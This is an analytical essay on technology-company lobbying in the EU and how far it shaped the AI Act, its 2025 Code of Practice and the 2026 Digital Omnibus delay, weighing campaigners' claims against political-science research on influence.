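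The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* provides another check, using data from the Brussels firm MEP Analytics. American technology companies held 699 meetings with 243 members of the European Parliament after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025. The leading companies averaged 44.5 meetings a month, up from 37.1 at the end of the Biden administration.

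Comparisons over longer periods are more likely to mislead. Transparency International EU counts 27,523 lobby meetings at the Commission since December 2024, more than in the previous five years combined. The increase is mostly due to a wider duty to publish meetings.

Shares of meetings are safer evidence of a shift in access than totals, especially for commissioners and their closest staff, who have had to publish their meetings since 2014. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory cite an analysis by the news service Table.Media, which found that companies had 40% of this group's meetings, business associations had 29%, and non-governmental organisations had 16%, down from 22% under the previous Commission.

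All these records leave out many contacts between lobbyists and officials. Chance encounters, unscheduled phone calls and emails do not count as meetings, and a lobbyist's texts to a diplomat during a negotiation go unrecorded. The Council does not require even its senior staff to publish their meetings.

The Commission's meetings with industry may also result from its plans rather than shape them. Officials choose whom they meet, and a Commission that has already decided to simplify digital rules will ask companies which rules bother them. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory accept part of this when they call corporate access "both a cause, and a reflection, of the EU's agenda". Access can also achieve little. Environmental groups found this on climate policy, despite having even more meetings than Google.

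### How researchers look for influence

Political scientists mostly use one of three methods to measure lobbying influence. Dür (2008) compares them in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* and finds serious weaknesses in each, so he recommends combining them.

Process tracing uses documents and interviews to reconstruct the steps by which officials reached a decision. A researcher might find that a sentence first appeared in a company's position paper, then in an official's draft and finally in the law. The researcher would then ask whether the official had another reason to write it. Done well, this comes closest to showing cause and effect, but it is slow, so a study can cover only a few decisions. Researchers tend to pick decisions where they already suspect influence. Participants may forget or have reasons to mislead, and the most important conversation may have left no record.

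Reputation surveys are quicker. Researchers ask lobbyists, officials or other experts to say who influenced a decision, which can reveal things that no document records. But the answers measure perceived influence. A lobbyist may exaggerate to impress clients or play down a success to avoid attention, and few officials like to admit that someone changed their mind. A company may also gain a reputation for influence partly because it tops a widely reported spending table.

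Preference attainment compares what a lobbyist asked for with the final decision. Researchers can use it for hundreds of organisations at once, and most large studies rely on it or something similar. However, it can't distinguish influence from luck. Suppose that 0 means no regulation and 100 means very strict regulation. A company wants 20, the Commission proposes 80, and the final law comes out at 60. The law has moved 20 points towards the company's position, but the company was just lucky if enough governments wanted 60 for reasons of their own.

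The method can also miss real influence. If the Parliament was about to raise the law from 80 to 95 and the company persuaded it not to, the law stays at 80. The company seems to have had no influence, although its lobbying made a difference of 15 points.

The two groups compared industry papers with the Digital Omnibus, a form of preference-attainment analysis, though without the systematic sampling of an academic study. This comparison can show that companies got much of what they wanted, but showing that lobbying was the reason would also require process tracing.

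### Do richer lobbyists win?

*Lobbying Influence* (Lowery, 2013) reviews a long line of research that has found much less influence than most people expect. A weak result does not prove that lobbying is useless, because two opposing sides may each have influence and cancel each other out. Companies also spend most when a law threatens them, so high spending can accompany a defeat that would have been worse without it.

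The best-known American study is *Lobbying and Policy Change* by Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009). They followed a random sample of 98 issues in Washington from 1999 to 2002 and interviewed more than 300 people involved. On most issues, policy did not change. The side with more money was hardly more likely to win, partly because rich and poor organisations were often on the same side.

In *Lobbying in the European Union* (2013), Klüver examined 56 Commission proposals and almost 2,700 interest groups. To estimate whether a policy had moved towards or away from a group, she used software to compare the wording of the group's submission with the Commission's texts. A group's success depended much less on its own characteristics than on its camp, meaning all those who wanted the policy to move in the same direction. Camps did better if they supplied more information, had more citizens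 behind them and controlled more jobs and investment.

Klüver's result partly supports LobbyControl's method of adding up spending across the industry rather than looking at Meta's budget alone. But lobbying sides form around issues, and digital companies are not always on the same side. An app developer may want strict rules for Apple's app store that Apple does not want, and the €151 million includes money from both sides of such disputes. Economic power is also different from a lobbying budget, since a large employer can worry a government without hiring any lobbyists.

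In *Interest Group Success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) found that business was less successful than citizen groups, which is the finding most at odds with the campaigners' account. They studied 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010 and the positions of more than 1,000 organisations and companies. They argue that the Commission and the Parliament often wanted more regulation, so companies were defending the status quo against both. Business did better where there was little conflict.

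This is a serious problem for the view that companies can usually use money to get their way in Brussels. It is less reassuring about the present, because the Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed looser rules in the Digital Omnibus, and the technology companies were also pushing for looser rules. If Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall are right about why business lost, it should now win more often, though such wins would still owe a lot to the Commission's own priorities.

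Stevens and De Bruycker (2020) help to explain why studies disagree about money. In *Influence, Affluence and Media Salience*, they found that wealthier groups had more influence on EU policies that the media largely ignored, but no clear advantage on prominent ones. That seems plausible, since a politician who votes on a famous law has to think about voters, while few voters will ever hear of a change to a technical annex. The finding also suggests that a yearly total for all lobbying is the wrong figure to look at, because a modest sum spent on an obscure clause may achieve more than a large campaign against a law that is in the news every week.

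### Power over what never gets proposed

All four of these studies start from issues that were already on the political agenda. Critics of such research, including Bachrach and Baratz in *Two Faces of Power* (1962), argue that the greatest power lies in keeping an issue off the agenda altogether. If companies persuaded the Commission to abandon the planned Digital Fairness Act before proposing it, a study of Commission proposals would miss their biggest success.

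Baumgartner and colleagues recognise a related problem in their results. Existing policy already reflects earlier struggles, which wealthy groups may well have won. If most lobbying changes nothing, those who benefit from the current rules keep their advantage, even though money seems to have had no effect on the issues sampled.

This argument is hard to test, since a law may be missing because industry blocked it or because few people wanted it. Crenson found a way to test it in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which depended heavily on U.S. Steel, did not pass one until 1962. Crenson argued that the company's reputation for power had kept the issue off Gary's agenda with hardly any open lobbying. If so, a register of budgets and meetings would have shown almost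 none of the company's influence.

A comparable case is much harder to find for the European Union. The EU's record does count against the strongest version of the argument, because between 2016 and 2024 it adopted its general data protection law, the two platform laws and the AI Act, all of which large technology companies had reason to resist. The companies did not control the agenda well enough to prevent these laws, but they may still have shaped the contents. Researchers could settle that only by examining the drafts, amendments and correspondence behind each law.

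## Did lobbying weaken the AI Act?

The AI Act is weaker today in several places where technology companies lobbied to weaken it. In most of those places, governments, European companies or officials wanted the same change. Some of the industry's larger demands failed. Companies could influence the rules mainly while the EU negotiated the law from 2021 to 2024, while experts drafted a voluntary code for AI models in 2024 and 2025, and when the EU amended the law in 2026.

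### The negotiations, 2021 to 2024

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it reserved the strictest duties short of a ban for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants or decide who gets credit. It proposed nothing for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and power chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Parliament and EU governments later considered rules for these models, and the companies that build them lobbied hard against new duties.

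Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, published in February 2023 without LobbyControl, concluded that the "lobby blitz generated the desired results". According to the report, the Parliament and the Council had postponed the discussion of general-purpose AI and narrowed the definition of AI, so that the law would cover fewer systems.

The postponement ended in spring 2023, when the Parliament moved to regulate general-purpose AI models, and the final law does regulate them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that Article 2 covers anyone who places such a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. Providers must document their models, and providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risks.

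Whether the AI Act was weakened depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose AI models, so the final law is stricter on them. But the Parliament had wanted every developer of such a model to reduce risks to fundamental rights, check its data for bias and limit environmental damage, and the final law requires less of most developers.

The definition of AI did become narrower. The 2021 text would have covered some ordinary statistical software. But the EU also wanted its definition to match the one used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and that is enough to explain much of the change.

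The clearest weakening is in who decides which systems are high-risk. Under the 2021 proposal, every system used in a listed area, such as hiring, counted as high-risk. Article 6(3) of the final law lets a company decide that its own system is exempt because it only does a narrow or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. A company that sells hiring software has an obvious interest in deciding that its product only does preparatory work. Corporate Europe Observatory criticised this in "Byte by byte", another 2023 report, which it published alone, and this criticism still holds.

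According to the same report, 66% of the meetings that members of the Parliament held on the AI Act in 2023 were with corporate interests, and for high-level Commission officials the share was 86%. Meta sent governments 134 pages of detailed amendments.

The strongest resistance to rules for general-purpose models came from the French, German and Italian governments, which had companies of their own to protect. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory describes this in *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, published in Social Europe. The French start-up Mistral AI put Cédric O, a former French secretary of state for digital affairs, in charge of its EU relations, and he helped persuade the French government to oppose the rules. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the law would harm Europe's competitiveness. In Germany, the start-up Aleph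 Alpha lobbied the government. Vranken calls this support for Big Tech "unexpected", but Mistral had its own reasons for wanting fewer duties. The law still included binding rules for these models, even though three of the EU's largest governments had sided with the companies.

Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith (2024), in *AI regulation in the European Union*, analysed responses to public consultations on European AI rules. Every type of organisation supported regulation in some form, but businesses were less worried about AI and wanted looser rules than other respondents did. The gap was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector. This fits the French and German case well, although the study did not measure whether respondents got the rules they wanted.

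### The Code of Practice, 2025

The AI Act describes the duties for general-purpose models only in broad terms. The voluntary Code of Practice details how providers can comply. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to write it, and about 1,000 participants could comment on the drafts in plenary sessions and workshops.

LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory published a joint report on the process in April 2025, based on interviews and lobby papers. Euronews reported their conclusion that technology companies had more access to the drafting than other participants and had "weakened the rules around advanced AI". Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* quotes the groups as saying that Big Tech had "structural advantages" from early on.

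The lobby papers clearly show what companies wanted. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, a version of the joint report, quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German lobby register that also opposes that draft, warns of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules".

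The next draft, in March 2025, did become weaker in one important respect. Providers of the most powerful models no longer had to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, which moved to a list of optional risks. But the draft kept a disputed provision on letting outside evaluators test these models. The final Code of July 2025 requires providers to consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but only four kinds of risk are always compulsory to assess, including cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. Meta still refused to sign, so it clearly had not got everything it wanted.

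The claim about access has some support from outside the two groups. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote in June that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end. The Commission had a practical reason to talk to these companies more than to others, because a voluntary code achieves little if they refuse to sign it. Their ability to refuse also gives them leverage that no other participant has.

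The two groups also objected to the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting. Kroet reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025) that the groups were taking the matter to the EU Ombudsman because they saw conflicts of interest. According to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025), they said the Commission had not responded to their criticism from April. Their complaint about the lack of a response is fair, but a conflict of interest at a consultancy would not show that the firm had changed the text.

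Besides companies, the American mission to the EU put pressure on the Commission by sending it a letter against the Code. The Commission's own priorities had also changed. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) noted that the Code was meant to explain a law from an earlier political period, while the Commission now wanted to cut red tape and make Europe a leading AI continent.

### From "no pause" to a delay

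In July 2025, more than a hundred companies, including Alphabet and Meta but also Mistral and the Dutch chip equipment maker ASML, asked the EU to postpone the AI Act. In response, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told Reuters that "there is no pause", as Becker reports in *EU sticks to timetable for AI Act*.

On 19 November the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk duties in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the part of the Digital Omnibus that amends the Act. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and the Parliament's committees followed on 18 March. SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) records that negotiators failed to reach a deal in April but succeeded on 7 May. The Parliament adopted the result in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives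 final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The law took effect on 27 July, eight months after the proposal and six days before the high-risk duties were due to apply.

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back*, which sets the Commission's proposed articles beside passages from industry papers. The table adds what the EU finally adopted in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

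| Industry demand | Commission proposal, November 2025 | Final law, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start high-risk duties at least 12 months after standards are ready (CCIA, DigitalEurope) | Start 6 or 12 months after standards or other support is ready, but by December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest | Fixed start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Pause the AI Act as a whole (Meta) | No | No |
| No registration of systems that companies exempt themselves (DOT Europe), or of any AI system (DigitalEurope) | No registration of self-exempted systems | Registration stays, with a shorter form |
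| Allow sensitive personal data for correcting bias in all AI systems (Google) | Yes, where "necessary" | Yes, where "strictly necessary" |
| A year's grace for marking AI-generated content (CCIA) | Six months | Four months |

### The delay in detail

The final law sets a separate start date for each of the two kinds of high-risk system. Duties for systems used in sensitive areas, such as hiring or education, were delayed sixteen months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

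CCIA and DigitalEurope had asked for the start date for the duties to depend on technical standards. These standards turn general requirements, such as accuracy, into steps that a company can follow and an inspector can check. The Commission accepted the link to standards but added final dates, so that late standards could not postpone the duties forever.

The Council and the Parliament then dropped the link and kept only the final dates. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for the Parliament (Niestadt, 2026), records that CCIA had come to want exactly that. The law therefore matches CCIA's demand, but CCIA had taken both dates from the Commission's proposal. Telecoms associations wanted the duties to wait until a year after the standards, and they did not get that.

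Fixed dates help companies in one way, because the duties can no longer start early if the standards are ready sooner. The sixteen-month delay also means that more systems may never have to comply, an effect the January report does not discuss. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the amended law lets the company keep selling new units of the same model. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

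### The register that survived

Companies that use the Article 6(3) exemption have to enter their system in a public EU database. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory see this as a concession companies made in return for being allowed to judge their own systems. If a recruitment company declares its software harmless, journalists and rejected applicants can at least find that out.

The Commission proposed to abolish this duty, calling it a disproportionate burden. DOT Europe had asked for the same thing. Both referred to systems that pose no "significant risk of harm to the health, safety or fundamental rights" of people. The shared wording is weak evidence of copying, because the phrase comes from Article 6(3).

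The two groups overstated the effect of the change when they wrote that it would remove "any possibility of public oversight". Companies would still have had to document their reasons, and national authorities could have asked to see them. But the public would have had no way of knowing which systems to ask about.

Niestadt reports that the EU's data protection authorities, the European consumer organisation BEUC and a European doctors' association objected, as did campaign groups in a joint letter of February 2026. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU, backed most of the proposal but did not want these decisions to stay inside companies. Both the Council and the Parliament's committees restored the duty in March.

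Under the final law, companies no longer have to include in the entry a summary of why they consider the system exempt or a list of the countries where they offer it. They must still name the condition they rely on for the exemption. Without the summary, doubtful exemptions are harder to spot, so industry gained something, but far less than the Commission had offered.

### Other wins and losses

Google was more successful with its demand on sensitive data. The AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems use data on matters such as ethnicity or health to find and correct bias, under strict conditions. The 2026 law extends this permission to other AI systems and models, as Google had asked, but restores the test of strict necessity that the Commission had wanted to loosen.

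CCIA was less successful on marking AI-generated content. It wanted six months on top of the Commission's six, but the legislators shortened the period, so the deadline for existing systems fell on 2 December 2026. They also added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent. Both changes suggest that the legislators did not simply follow the industry.

One of the largest exemptions went to machinery makers. In March, several business associations had asked for AI in particular products to be covered by the laws on those products instead of the AI Act. The legislators agreed to this for machinery, provided that the Commission adds matching safety requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. This supports DigitalEurope's claim that it speaks for manufacturers as well as Big Tech.

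### Who else wanted a weaker law?

Late standards are the best explanation for some delay. The European Union blames the delay on them in the preamble to the 2026 law, and also on member states that were slow to appoint supervisory authorities. In The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, the lawyer Joerg Heidrich calls the delay inevitable because companies could hardly have met the original date. The European Economic and Social Committee, which is not a technology lobby, also supported linking the duties to standards.

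But the standards were already late in July 2025, when Regnier ruled out a pause. The delay became more pressing as the deadline approached, yet it doesn't fully explain why the Commission changed its mind within five months. It doesn't explain the attack on the register at all, because companies can fill in the registration form without technical standards.

The wider turn towards deregulation explains more of that. In a 2024 report on European competitiveness, the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi blamed heavy regulation for holding companies back. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement carried by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), traces the new law to that report and to EU leaders' call in November 2024 for a "simplification revolution". The Commission has since proposed ten simplification packages, including some on farming and chemicals. Google and Meta are unlikely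 to have caused all of this, although other industries lobbied for the parts that affected them.

Some politicians also wanted the delay themselves. In *Agreement reached* (2026), the EPP Group, the Parliament's largest, says its "biggest priority" was to give companies more time. Companies may have helped to shape that view, but a centre-right party would dislike red tape even without lobbying from Meta.

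The effect of pressure from the Trump administration is harder to judge. LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory attribute the delay to a year-long campaign by the administration and Big Tech. The letter about the Code shows that the administration did press the Commission on AI rules. But the administration and the companies wanted much the same thing, so the outcome doesn't show which had more influence, or whether either had any.

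The Commission published no impact assessment, saying the changes were technical and left no options worth comparing. There is therefore no public record of the alternatives it rejected, which makes the influence of lobbying harder to judge. The Commission did consult widely, and its last call for evidence drew 513 responses. Businesses asked for a later date, campaign groups opposed one, and small companies mostly wanted guidance and support instead of legal changes.

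On this evidence, some delay would probably have happened even without Big Tech's lobbying, because so many others wanted it and the standards weren't ready. Industry pressure is more likely to have contributed to the proposal to abolish the register, but European telecoms companies also supported that proposal, and it failed.

### Insurers, Google and data protection

The January report also covers the Commission's separate proposal to amend the EU's data protection law, and one of its examples shows the limits of comparing texts. The Commission wanted to relax Article 22, which restricts decisions that a computer makes without human involvement, such as refusing a loan. The two groups quote CCIA, which had complained about overlapping definitions, but conclude that "mainly insurance sector lobbying" was decisive. Insurance Europe, the insurers' association, had asked for almost exactly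 this change.

The two groups could easily have credited Big Tech with the insurers' success if they had read only technology companies' papers. Their correction is honest, but it relies on the same kind of comparison, so someone who read the banks' papers might correct it again.

In another of the groups' examples, the Commission's proposal matches Google's request less closely than they suggest. People have a right to see the data that a company holds on them. In August 2025 Google asked the German government to let companies refuse when answering would take "disproportionate effort". The Commission instead proposed letting them refuse people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Both changes would help Google, but only Google's wording would let a company refuse an honest request because answering it would take too much effort.

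Duffy and Vranken's joint study of October 2026 deals with this data protection proposal, which is still under negotiation, not with the amended AI Act. They say the text that the governments agreed in October restored many of the Commission's proposals and in some cases further weakened the remaining safeguards.

The study is closer to process tracing than the January report because it follows the Council's reversal over time and draws on internal correspondence, such as the Meta lobbyist's March email. However, it does not show what happened after that email. A reply from the Danish official, or a Danish amendment that repeated Meta's arguments, would be much better evidence that Meta had changed a government's position.
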